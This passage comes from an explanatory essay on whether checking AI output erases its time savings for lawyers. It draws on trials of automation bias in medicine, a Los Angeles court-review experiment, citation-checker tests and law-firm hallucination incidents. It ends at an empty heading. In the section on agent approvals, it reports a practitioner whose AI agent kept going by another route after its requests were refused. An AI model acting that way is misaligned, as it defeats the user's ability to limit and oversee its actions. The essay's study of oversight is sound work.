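If a lawyer has to check everything, AI may save no time at all. Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that any gain in efficiency brings a correspondingly greater need to check the output by hand, so that AI is often of negligible net value to lawyers. Austin (2026) gives the idea as a formula in a post also called *The Verification-Value Paradox*:

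net value of AI = efficiency gains − verification costs

Yuvaraj calls this a hypothesis in *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI*. He reasons that lawyers must stand by the accuracy of everything they produce, and that mistakes harm clients more as lawyers come to trust AI more.

The subtraction is clearly right, but it doesn't imply that the two sides grow together. In Lijo's model, checking time falls as the AI improves. Yuvaraj could reply that this doesn't help a lawyer who must check every citation, because looking up 30 citations takes just as long when all of them are correct. Liu and colleagues also lend him some support. They found that newer ChatGPT models put more citations in each document and drew them from less well-known cases, which are harder to verify.

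Practitioners have objected that checking is nothing new. *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox*, a critique on the Canadian legal site Slaw, points out that lawyers already check junior colleagues' memos, summaries of evidence and expert reports. It argues that editing a decent draft is quicker than starting from a blank page, and that Yuvaraj has no measurements of lawyers' time to disprove this. That criticism is fair, though the critique gives no timings either. A reader replied that an invented case can take a long time to rule out, because the search for it never succeeds.

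Both are partly right, and the size of the problem depends on what the lawyer would have done without AI. A lawyer should read any case before citing it, even one found in a database, so reading a real case that an AI tool suggested adds no work. Checking false leads does add work. At a 5% error rate, a brief with 30 citations contains one or two of them on average, which is annoying but unlikely to take up the hours saved on research. Lawyers who used to cite cases without reading them will spend more time on proper checking, but they should have been doing it anyway.

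The best available timings come from outside legal research. In GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks, an expert takes an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a draft. Lijo calculates that even instant, perfect drafts could make this work at most 3.7 times faster, because someone still has to review them. OpenAI's announcement gave a figure of roughly 100 times, which counts only the model's time. If the expert rejects 61% of GPT-5's drafts and redoes those tasks from scratch, the work is only 1.12 times faster.

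Scientists report something similar. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) cites a survey of 637 scientists in which 46% of those who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of the time saved checking its output. The question covered only people who were saving time, so it leaves out anyone for whom checking cancelled the benefit.

The time a tool saves must also exceed the time lost to any extra errors. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three more errors per hundred tasks, it is worth using only if an escaped error takes less than 600 minutes to undo. Lijo puts the break-even point at about 48 minutes for the consultants who used GPT-4 on the brand problem, and few wrong investment recommendations can be undone that quickly.

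### Tasks that are quicker to check than to do

Law Journal Newsletters (2026) describes checking as light for low-stakes tasks and heavy for core legal work. Stakes matter, but so does the time that checking takes compared with doing the task. Williams separates errors of commission, which a lawyer can check against a record, from omissions, which a lawyer can find only by redoing the work. Many tasks involve both:

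| Task | Checking what is there | Finding what is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Finding one case that supports a point | Much quicker than the search: open the case and read the passage | Seldom matters if one good case is enough |
| Extracting dates and amounts from an invoice | Quick: compare them with the invoice | Quick, because the invoice is short |
| Summarising a 500-page record | Fairly quick if each statement has a page reference | About as slow as reading the record |
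| Confirming that no contrary authority exists | There is little on the page to check | As slow as doing the search again |

AI saves the most time on tasks like the first two. It saves almost no time on the last one if the lawyer checks properly, so the paradox holds there. It can still be useful for an extra search after the lawyer's own, since the lawyer can quickly confirm any contrary case it finds.

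When checking takes a lot of work, Williams gives the lawyer five options. She can turn down the task, do it without AI, use AI only for the parts she can verify, check everything however much work it takes, or check what she can and accept the remaining risk. Using AI only for the parts she can verify often seems best. For the 500-page record, for example, an AI tool could build a chronology with page references while the lawyer reads the key testimony herself. Williams also notes that existing studies of legal AI do not measure how likely people are to catch its errors, so a lawyer who accepts the remaining risk can only guess how large it is.

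### Automated checkers as second reviewers

Software can provide a second review at low cost. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran them through eleven AI systems. The best, GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors for about 30 cents a paper, and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. Running the same model several times found nothing new, so the gain came from combining different systems.

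Even so, 93 is a poor result for eleven reviewers. If their misses had been independent, the chance of all eleven missing a given error would have been about 1 in 6,500, and the group should have caught every error. All seven errors they missed had been made by deleting text from the papers. In one paper, Litvak removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. A careful reviewer would have asked about this, but none of the systems flagged it. It is similarly hard to notice when a legal brief leaves out a controlling case.

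Litvak did not measure false alarms. The best system made 512 comments, about seven for every planted error it caught, and the eleven systems together made more than 3,600. Some of the other comments may have been correct, since the original papers had flaws too, but a person would have to read them to find out. The test covered only psychology, and nobody knows how closely the planted errors resemble the mistakes in ordinary papers.

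Other tests show a similar partial overlap. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors in astrophysics papers and found correlations of 0.2 to 0.54 between the errors that different systems caught. If two checkers each miss 30% of errors, 9% would get past both if their misses were independent, but 13% to 20% would with correlations in that range.

A reviewing model from a different company won't necessarily catch more errors than the model that did the work. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by an AI model. Two fresh reviews by the same model caught 42.7% of them, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 caught 56.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A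 small, cheap model from another company did no better than the original model reviewing its own work.

Gorbett and colleagues also found that accuracy mattered more than variety. They tested 15 models on simple true-or-false claims and trained small classifiers to read each model's judgment from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly. These models judged fixed claims, and errors may be more closely related when one model checks another's writing.

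They also devised a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Each checker judges a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If both checkers accept both claims, they have made the same mistake. A firm could similarly ask two checkers whether a case supports a proposition and, separately, whether it supports the contrary. This gives only a minimum number of shared errors, because it misses cases where both checkers accept the false claim and reject the true one.

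The most useful test of checking legal citations comes from Liu and colleagues, who planted errors in excerpts from real appeal briefs. An agent based on GPT-5, with access to legal databases, found 84.4% of the errors. It caught 95.2% of false quotations and 83.2% of misrepresented holdings, but only 52.8% of wrong page numbers, which are hard to check in free databases. These rates are high enough to be useful, but about 59% of the agent's warnings were false alarms. Claude Opus 4.8, running in Anthropic's Claude Code agent, found fewer of the errors (62.8%), but only about 24% of its warnings were false alarms.

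False alarms would be a bigger problem in practice than in the test, where about a quarter of the citations contained an error. In a brief where only 5% do, the checker would have fewer real errors to find and more correct citations to flag by mistake. Many of the false alarms in the test involved real cases that were missing from CourtListener. GPT-5 wrongly flagged a quarter of these cases, and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged about two thirds. A lawyer with a Westlaw subscription can check a flagged case in a minute, but someone without a subscription may delete a correct citation.

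The order of the checks also matters. If the software goes first and passes a citation, the lawyer may become the trusting second reviewer who catches only 20% of the remaining errors. A firm could withhold the software's results until the lawyer has finished, then have the lawyer recheck every citation that only one of them flagged. This would keep the two checks independent, but it would take the lawyer longer than checking only what the software flagged. The software is weak at catching omissions in any order, so a firm that cares about them needs someone to research the question without first reading the draft.

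## What experiments show about people reviewing AI work

Reviewers usually read an AI's answer before forming their own, which can make its errors harder to notice. Researchers have studied this mostly in medicine, where they can give doctors deliberately wrong advice and count how often the doctors follow it. The closest equivalent in law is a 2026 experiment on debt cases in Los Angeles, which combined a narrow AI task with human review.

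### Why reviewers miss errors

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation, where autopilots did not eliminate crashes, partly because crews became complacent. *Black Box Warning*, an article on AI advice about infectious diseases, quotes Skitka and colleagues' argument that people who receive automated cues put less effort into seeking other information. It also cites a study of automated heart-trace readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and patients received unnecessary drugs in 10% of cases.

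*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) distinguishes between following a system's bad advice and failing to act because the system raised no alarm. The second mistake may be just as common. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. They seem to have taken the lack of a prompt as reassurance. The study was small and its cases contained unusually many AI errors, but a lawyer could easily react the same way to a citation checker that raises no warning.

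Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, is another likely cause. A fluent draft may well make it worse, since confident prose can make an answer seem more certain than it is, but Sánchez found no study that tested this directly. There is better evidence on what happens when people check the answers. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave people long GPT-4 answers and let them research the claims online. Afterwards the participants were more confident in the answers, even the wrong ones. Reviewers who look mainly for evidence that an answer is right will often find something that seems to support it.

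Reviewers also become less vigilant when errors are rare. Claude Code, Anthropic's software-writing agent, asks its user for approval before running certain commands. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among many ordinary ones. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests. Fatigue, habit and a wish to finish could all have contributed.

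Time pressure and task difficulty make automation bias more common, according to reviews that van Zyl cites. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) report in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* that people defer to an AI more as its answers become harder to check. This is a problem for legal work, where unsupported citations and omissions are the errors that take the longest to find.

Incorrect advice can also mislead people when they think it came from a human. Sánchez cites an experiment that gave physicians the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The advice lowered their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

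### Doctors who received wrong advice

In a 2023 experiment on automation bias in medicine, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each image and believed it came from a new AI product, but the researchers had prepared the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

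| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the images that came with wrong suggestions. The table doesn't show how they performed without advice, so part of each gap may come from right suggestions improving their accuracy. Liu, Han and colleagues' review cites a study of 223 healthcare professionals that did measure accuracy without AI advice, and wrong advice lowered it significantly.

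As Sánchez points out, a 30% error rate is far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the answers. In a Swedish trial of real screening with about 106,000 women, radiologists who used AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard method, in which two radiologists read each image. Radiologists correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women under both methods. They can therefore be misled by wrong suggestions and still do better overall with a system that is usually right.

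Newer experiments have used language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan, run between June and August 2025, of 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. They worked through six written cases and could consult a language model's recommendations. For one group, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations. According to Sánchez, that group reasoned less accurately than the group with unaltered advice. The errors misled physicians even though they knew about AI's weaknesses and did not have to look at its advice.

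Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, tested an AI assistant that listens to consultations and suggests diagnoses during them. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients who presented difficult cases. The doctors included the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. One of the researchers was affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

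The assistant also ran in the background when the doctors couldn't see it, which provided a baseline for measuring over-reliance. When its suggestion was wrong, doctors who saw it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time. Doctors who did not see it did so 38.8% of the time, since some cases lead doctors and the model to the same mistake. The 17-point difference is the best estimate of the assistant's influence. It was not statistically significant, and with so few doctors the true effect could be much larger or close to zero.

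A much larger trial found no sign that doctors copied an AI's assessments. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. Before seeing the specialist, two thirds of the patients described their problem to a chatbot, which wrote a report with a history, preliminary diagnoses and suggested tests. The researchers trained a classifier to tell from the specialists' notes which patients had used the chatbot, but it did little better than chance. The diagnoses, tests and treatment plans in the notes also did not differ significantly between patients who had used the chatbot and those who had not.

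This is reassuring about routine use, but it does not show that the specialists would have caught a wrong report. Nobody planted errors in the reports, and the specialists spent an average of 15 seconds reading each report. Some may have avoided copying because they paid little attention. That explanation isn't entirely satisfactory, though, because 72 of the 111 found the chatbot useful for their decisions, and most of those 72 valued its diagnostic suggestions. A classifier that looks for general differences between notes could also miss a few cases where a doctor adopted a bad idea.

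### When a person and an AI do better together

Review can improve on what a person does alone and still be worse than leaving the AI's answer as it is. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, examined both comparisons in a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They converted the results to a common scale, Hedges' g, which is roughly

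g = (average score of the combination − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation of the scores

Combinations of people and AI scored 0.64 higher on this scale than people working alone, a medium to large gain. They scored 0.23 lower than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The loss was 0.27 for tasks that required a choice among fixed options. Content creation tasks showed an apparent gain of 0.19, but it was not statistically significant.

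The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people were better, combining the two produced a gain of 0.46 over people alone, and when the AI was better, it produced a loss of 0.54 compared with the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for different tasks. The AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. On the hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the two together 69%. On the birds, people scored 81% and the combination 90%. A plausible explanation is that people who know a subject well also know when to overrule the AI.

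The gap was even larger in a later medical trial that Sánchez reviews. In it, 50 physicians, half of them using GPT-4, worked through complex written cases. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not measure why the physicians failed to benefit. They may have asked poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that conflicted with their first impressions.

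These averages may not hold for newer systems or other ways of dividing the work. Most of the systems in the meta-analysis predate today's language models, and Recchia and colleagues note that the loss disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave a complete answer and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned different parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 was not statistically significant. Dividing the work this way is a form of scope restriction, and it deserves much more testing.

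Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the same 74 papers and concluded that the experiments had given people little chance to learn. A typical experiment was a single session of about 30 tasks with no practice. Only ten papers had conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each task. When people received the AI's explanations but not this feedback, the person and AI together scored 0.31 below the better of the two working alone. When people received both, the pair scored 0.30 above the better of the two, although the range of uncertainty included zero. No study randomly varied the feedback, so other differences between the experiments may explain part of the gap.

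Lawyers often work in the conditions in which reviewers did worst. An associate who approves a wrong citation may learn of it months later, or never. But a lawyer may know things the model does not, such as what a witness is likely to say. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment with more encouraging results and found that its participants had probably helped mainly by contributing knowledge the model lacked. They expect this advantage to shrink as models improve. It should last longest for facts that nobody has written down.

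### The Los Angeles test of both safeguards

Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, tested a narrow AI tool together with human review on real court files. A court can enter a default judgment against a defendant who does not respond to a lawsuit. In debt collection cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, only 6% of defendants respond, so court staff usually have to find any defects themselves. The staff receive up to 30,000 requests for default judgment a year. Research attorneys spend an average of four minutes on each request and must check more than a dozen legal requirements in that time.

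Worledge and colleagues found many errors that the court had missed when they audited 188 cases in which it had granted default judgments to debt buyers, companies that buy unpaid debts from the original lenders. About 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment, such as a claim filed too late. Another 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the award, and 32% contained errors that the company should have had to correct before judgment. In a random sample of 92 requests for default judgment, the court had rejected none on these grounds, although six had defects serious enough to prevent judgment.

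Working with judges and court attorneys, the researchers built an assistant that checks seven fixed requirements. Its design puts several of the limits from a well-drawn task boundary into practice:

- It searches the file, which averages about 55 pages, for the pages relevant to one part of a requirement.
- GPT-4.1 copies out the quotations and tables it needs from those pages.
- Ordinary software looks for each passage in the original file. It discards any passage it cannot find and replaces the rest with the exact original text.
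- GPT-4.1 then recommends "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", with a short explanation that cites the remaining passages.

The reviewer can open each citation and see the passage highlighted on the original page. Even when a quotation matches the source, the model may have misread it, so a person makes the decision.

Worledge and colleagues randomly divided 66 law students into two groups. Both received 80 minutes of training, which a court attorney helped design, and then reviewed 12 cases each, with ten minutes allowed per case. Both groups used the same checklist, but only one saw the assistant's recommendations. The researchers compared 204 reviews from each group with labels that at least two of three trained annotators had agreed on.

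Students with the assistant were right about 94% of the time, compared with 88% for those without it, a gain of 5.3 percentage points. They also needed 25.9% less time, or about 37 seconds per requirement instead of 49. The results differed considerably by requirement:

| Requirement | Students alone | Students with AI | AI alone | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of the last payment date, within the four-year time limit | 78% | 88% | 87% | 34% |
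| Proof of the balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 95% | 94% | 30% |
| Proof of the debtor's last known address | 85% | 92% | 89% | 31% |
| Proof of every later owner of the debt | 88% | 93% | 92% | 18% |
| A contract or statement showing agreement to the debt | 95% | 98% | 96% | 7% |
| A valid sworn declaration | 97% | 99% | 98% | 30% |
| A request no larger than the original claim | 90% | 91% | 93% | 24% |

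The gains in accuracy were statistically significant only for the first three requirements. For these, a reviewer must search many pages for a particular fact, which is slow to find but quick to confirm once someone points to it. Tracing the owners of a debt takes more reasoning, and AI saved less time on it, an amount that was not statistically significant. For the last requirement, the students with AI were slightly less accurate than the AI alone.

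### What the reviewers caught and what they missed

Much of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. In 11 of the 204 reviews, the case had a defect that should have prevented judgment. Students without the assistant rejected eight of these, and students with it rejected nine. The share of valid cases correctly accepted on the same requirements rose from 82% without the assistant to 91% with it. Fewer false alarms save the court work, but a defendant can lose part of their wages when a reviewer misses a defect.

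The assistant seemed to help more with excessive requests, where students caught 17 of 18 with it and 11 of 18 without it. Worledge and colleagues warn that this difference comes from only one or two cases. For debtors' addresses, students caught slightly fewer defects with the assistant, 12 of 19 compared with 13 of 19 without it. Two requirements had no defects, so the high scores there show only that reviewers rarely raised false alarms.

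The students also accepted some wrong recommendations on questions that students without the assistant had answered correctly. This over-reliance appeared across the requirements but affected few cases in each. Overall, the students caught most of the assistant's mistakes.

Averaged over the seven requirements, the assistant alone was wrong 7.3% of the time, and the students using it were wrong 6.3% of the time. If the students caught just over half of its mistakes, about 3.6 percentage points of error would have remained, so the other 2.7 points or so must have come from students overruling correct recommendations. This gives some support to Young's concern that a reviewer can be a risk factor. Review still reduced the error rate slightly overall, but the difference was not statistically significant.

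Even so, this result is better than Vaccaro and colleagues' averages would suggest. The assistant was more accurate than unaided students on every requirement, and in earlier experiments, adding people to an AI that outperformed them usually made results worse. The cited passages may have helped the students tell when to overrule the assistant. The experiment did not test this, because no group received recommendations without citations or used a general chatbot. Both groups also had the fixed checklist, which the court does not normally use, so the 5.3 points exclude any effect of the checklist itself.

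The students were new to the work, while court staff may have handled hundreds of cases. Experienced staff might need less help or be better at spotting a bad recommendation. The students also had more time than the court's four minutes. At their average speed, students with the assistant took a little over four minutes to review seven requirements, and those without it took almost six. With only four minutes, unaided reviewers might miss more, so the assistant could help more, but hurried reviewers might also stop opening the citations.

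The labels were also imperfect. Annotators initially agreed on the written-off balance 92% of the time, while students with the assistant scored 95% against the final labels, so some of the remaining "errors" may be reasonable disagreements. Most importantly, the experiment lasted one evening, so it could not measure how carefully people would check the thousandth recommendation. Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study with the court, which should provide better evidence.

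### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Quotations linked to their sources have the best supporting evidence in legal work, but most of that evidence concerns speed. Besides their own results, Worledge and colleagues cite an experiment in which 206 law students read legal complaints. When an AI highlighted the relevant passages, the students finished 30% faster with no measured loss of quality. AI summaries alone, which give readers more text to check instead of directing them to the original, improved neither speed nor quality.

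Links can also help reviewers notice omissions, though nobody seems to have shown this in a trial. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) describes a prototype for checking summaries of sworn testimony. A language model lists the key facts in the transcript, with page and line numbers, and the program marks which ones a summary includes, leaves out or misstates. In one example, a summary described a $10 million life insurance policy, but the cited testimony mentioned only the amount, not life insurance. This is a promising way to show reviewers what is missing, but the program can't flag a fact that the model failed to list.

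A warning about a particular answer can also help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomised trial with 72 physicians, all trained in AI. They worked on six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. One group also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a percentage rating from three other language models with a red, amber or green light. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

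The trial tested both cues together, so it can't show which one worked. The rating for each case seems more useful, because a reviewer can't tell from a general accuracy figure which answers to distrust. A law firm could do something similar with an automated citation checker, but a green light on a wrong answer might well make matters worse, and errors that several models share would be the most likely to get one.

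The evidence on explanations is mixed. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference on average. Explanations can increase over-reliance, because a model can argue persuasively for a wrong answer and the reasons it gives may not reflect how it reached that answer. Sánchez therefore favours giving users something they can check, such as an identified source.

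The format of an AI's answer also affects how well people review it. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 cases each. Those who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI. A diagnosis alone or a list of five possible diagnoses produced no significant gain. When GPT-4's first diagnosis and its explanation were both wrong, radiologists accepted that diagnosis 80% of the time if it came first in the list, compared with about 30% in the other two formats.

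Step-by-step reasoning may have helped the radiologists find mistakes, but the advice that came with it was also more often correct. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, 75% when it gave a bare diagnosis, and 65% when it gave a list and only the first item counted. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning was not significant among cases where all the formats were equally right or wrong, but Spitzer and colleagues still found an advantage when they adjusted for correctness across all cases. More trials, ideally with the same diagnosis in every format, should settle the matter.

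Deciding before seeing the AI's answer should reduce anchoring, and some medical teachers already require trainees to do it, but direct evidence that it works is weak. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students ranked possible diagnoses before and after they could consult a chatbot. The chatbot improved their accuracy, but no group saw the AI's answer first, so the study can't show whether the order mattered. Deciding first also means doing much of the task by hand, so a firm may want to reserve it for the most important questions or for a sample of the work.

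An alternative that takes fewer resources is to show the reviewer arguments for both sides. Recchia and colleagues asked 192 people difficult questions and told them that the model was right most of the time. Reading arguments for both possible answers made people more accurate when the model was wrong but did not improve overall accuracy, probably because the arguments also made some people doubt correct answers. The method may suit questions where a missed error would do much more harm than an unnecessary second look.

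Planted errors are mainly useful for measuring how well reviewers detect mistakes. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends adding known errors to an agent's output and recording how many the reviewer catches. This would give a detection rate, which can't be inferred from Young's low rate of changes at Garfield. A precise estimate requires many planted errors. A reviewer who catches 16 of 20 has an estimated detection rate of 80%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. The planted errors also need to include unsupported citations and omissions, because almost any diligent reviewer would do well on a test with only invented cases.

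Telling reviewers which planted errors they missed could help them learn. Berger and colleagues' results make this plausible, but an experiment would have to confirm it. A firm that tries it must keep a reliable record of the planted errors and remove every one before filing.

Training alone has the least support as a remedy. In the first trial in Pakistan, 20 hours of training did not protect physicians from wrong advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may still have helped. Training in checking a particular kind of output, such as comparing a quotation with the court opinion, may well work better than general lessons about AI.

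### How often people approve agents' requests

Agents make review harder because they can ask for approval dozens of times in one session. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. This does not prove that users are careless, since most of the commands are probably safe. A test with planted commands is more worrying, because the testers caught only 143 of 1,053 (13.6%). However, they were not working on their own projects, so they may have cared less about damage. Anthropic also published these figures while replacing most permission requests with an automated check, so it had a reason to emphasise the weakness of human approval.

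The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts work. A plan is easier to understand than a line of code, and it comes when the user is thinking about the goal. Users may also reject plans because they prefer another approach, so the two rates do not measure the same kind of judgment. Still, a law firm would probably get more careful decisions by asking a lawyer to approve the research plan and the final email than by asking for approval of every search in between.

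Many people stop reviewing altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had allowed actions without a prompt. In 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the user's files, so even an attentive user would have struggled to make a good decision.

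Reviewing fewer requests does not necessarily make people more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), some participants wrote rules in advance about what an agent could do alone and what it had to ask about. They saw fewer requests for actions that went beyond their instructions, but approved more of them. Of the 148 such actions that went ahead, participants had approved 133 when asked, and 15 had run automatically. Because these participants saw only the requests they had chosen to review, their approval rate is hard to compare with that of people who saw every request.

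Refusing an AI agent's request may not stop it either. One software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, but the agent continued by another route, and the practitioner could no longer tell whether it was staying within the intended limit. For important limits, having software block the action entirely is therefore safer than relying on a person to keep refusing.

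Approval rates also don't measure other forms of supervision. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt agents more often. They appear to move from approving actions to monitoring them. Monitoring can work for a program that is easy to restore, but an interruption comes too late once an agent has sent a privileged document to the other side.

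### Whether reviewers lose their skills

People who rely on AI may gradually become worse at the work they are supposed to check. The most direct evidence comes from four endoscopy centres in Poland that introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Researchers compared 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without the AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The share in which the doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

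van Zyl calls this the clearest real-world demonstration that constant AI support can weaken unaided performance. Sánchez is more cautious, and rightly so. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors or patients, and the two periods may have differed in the patients' health or for seasonal reasons. Adjusting for other factors did not remove the decline, but one study over a few months cannot show that the doctors had lost a skill permanently. They may simply have become less attentive when the AI was off.

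Evidence from other kinds of work is weaker. Van Zyl cites a survey of 666 people in which frequent users of AI tools scored lower on critical thinking. The survey can't show whether AI use lowered their scores, because people who find critical thinking difficult may also use AI more.

Trainees face a different problem, which Liu, Han and colleagues call "never-skilling". Someone who has always received a list of likely diagnoses may never learn to produce one. Junior lawyers used to learn the law by doing research and writing first drafts, so they could be in a similar position if AI takes over that work. They could still look up a citation, but they would find it harder to notice a missing argument because that requires knowing what a good brief should contain.

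*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests rotating people between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. A firm could have associates research one matter in ten without AI and compare the results over time. This would use up some of the hours AI saves, but it would keep the associates in practice and help the firm notice early if their unaided work got worse.

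## How review failed in law firms, courts and consultancies

Reviewers in an experiment know that checking the AI's work is their job. In a law firm, several people may handle a brief without any of them opening the cases it cites, even when firm policy requires them to. Court orders and letters of apology explain how this happened in some of the incidents since *Mata*, and who found the errors.

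### A policy without a required step

Sullivan & Cromwell, a Wall Street law firm with more than 900 lawyers, advises OpenAI on deploying AI safely. On 9 April 2026 it filed an emergency motion in the federal bankruptcy court in Manhattan for the liquidators of Prince Global Holdings, a Cambodian conglomerate. The motion cited invented cases and misquoted real ones. According to Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court*, the motion also misquoted the Bankruptcy Code. Boies Schiller Flexner, another law firm in the case, found the errors.

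Sullivan & Cromwell learned of the problem on Thursday 16 April. Andrew Dietderich, who co-heads its restructuring group, phoned Boies Schiller the next day to thank the firm and apologise (Insurance Journal, 2026). On Saturday he wrote to the judge, Martin Glenn. In *Mata*, by contrast, the lawyers stood by their invented cases after the other side questioned them.

Dietderich's letter describes two safeguards, a policy on AI and a general review of legal citations. Under the policy, lawyers had to complete two training modules before they could use AI tools, and the firm tracked who had finished, according to Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing*. The firm told them to "trust nothing and verify everything". Wilbur (2026), in *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors*, adds that the firm's office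 manual required an independent check of all AI output before anything went to a court or client. Dietderich wrote that the lawyers had not followed the AI policy and that the citation review had missed the invented citations.

The citation review's failure is the more surprising one. An invented case is easy to catch by looking it up, so the reviewer probably looked up only some of the cases or checked only the form of the citations. The review also missed errors that people had made without AI, which suggests that it was already weak. Dietderich did not name the AI tool. If the drafter used one outside the firm's own system, the training requirement would not have prevented that.

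Some of the roughly 40 errors in this case were human. Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations’ Letter* (2026) explains that this number comes from the firm's own list of corrections. The list covers several documents besides the motion and includes people's formatting mistakes in citations to human rights reports. Global Legal Post reports 42 inaccuracies, all in the motion.

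The firm filed a corrected motion and reviewed its other filings in the case, where it found clerical mistakes but no more AI errors. Above the Law estimates that the liquidators lost a couple of weeks in their effort to trace billions of dollars in cryptocurrency for the victims of an alleged fraud.

The policy told lawyers what to do, but apparently nothing stopped the motion from being filed when they didn't do it. A required step before filing would have stopped it. For example, the person who files documents could refuse to submit a brief until someone has supplied a copy of every cited authority with the relevant passage marked. Above the Law recommends a more demanding process, in which a junior lawyer prints out the cases and checks every line, and a more senior lawyer then does the same. This takes many hours, and the second check adds much less if the senior lawyer trusts the junior's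 marks.

Stricter rules can have the same weakness. Wilbur describes *Reddy v. Saroya*, in which the Alberta Court of Appeal held a Calgary lawyer responsible for invented citations in a written argument that an outside contractor had drafted. The lawyer had banned AI tools at the firm, but the ban provided no way to check the contractor's work. After two of its lawyers cited fictitious cases in a suit against Walmart, the American firm Morgan & Morgan reminded its more than 1,000 lawyers that doing so could get them fired. This threat gives lawyers a reason to check their citations, but it doesn't help colleagues notice unchecked ones.

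### Six hours of editing

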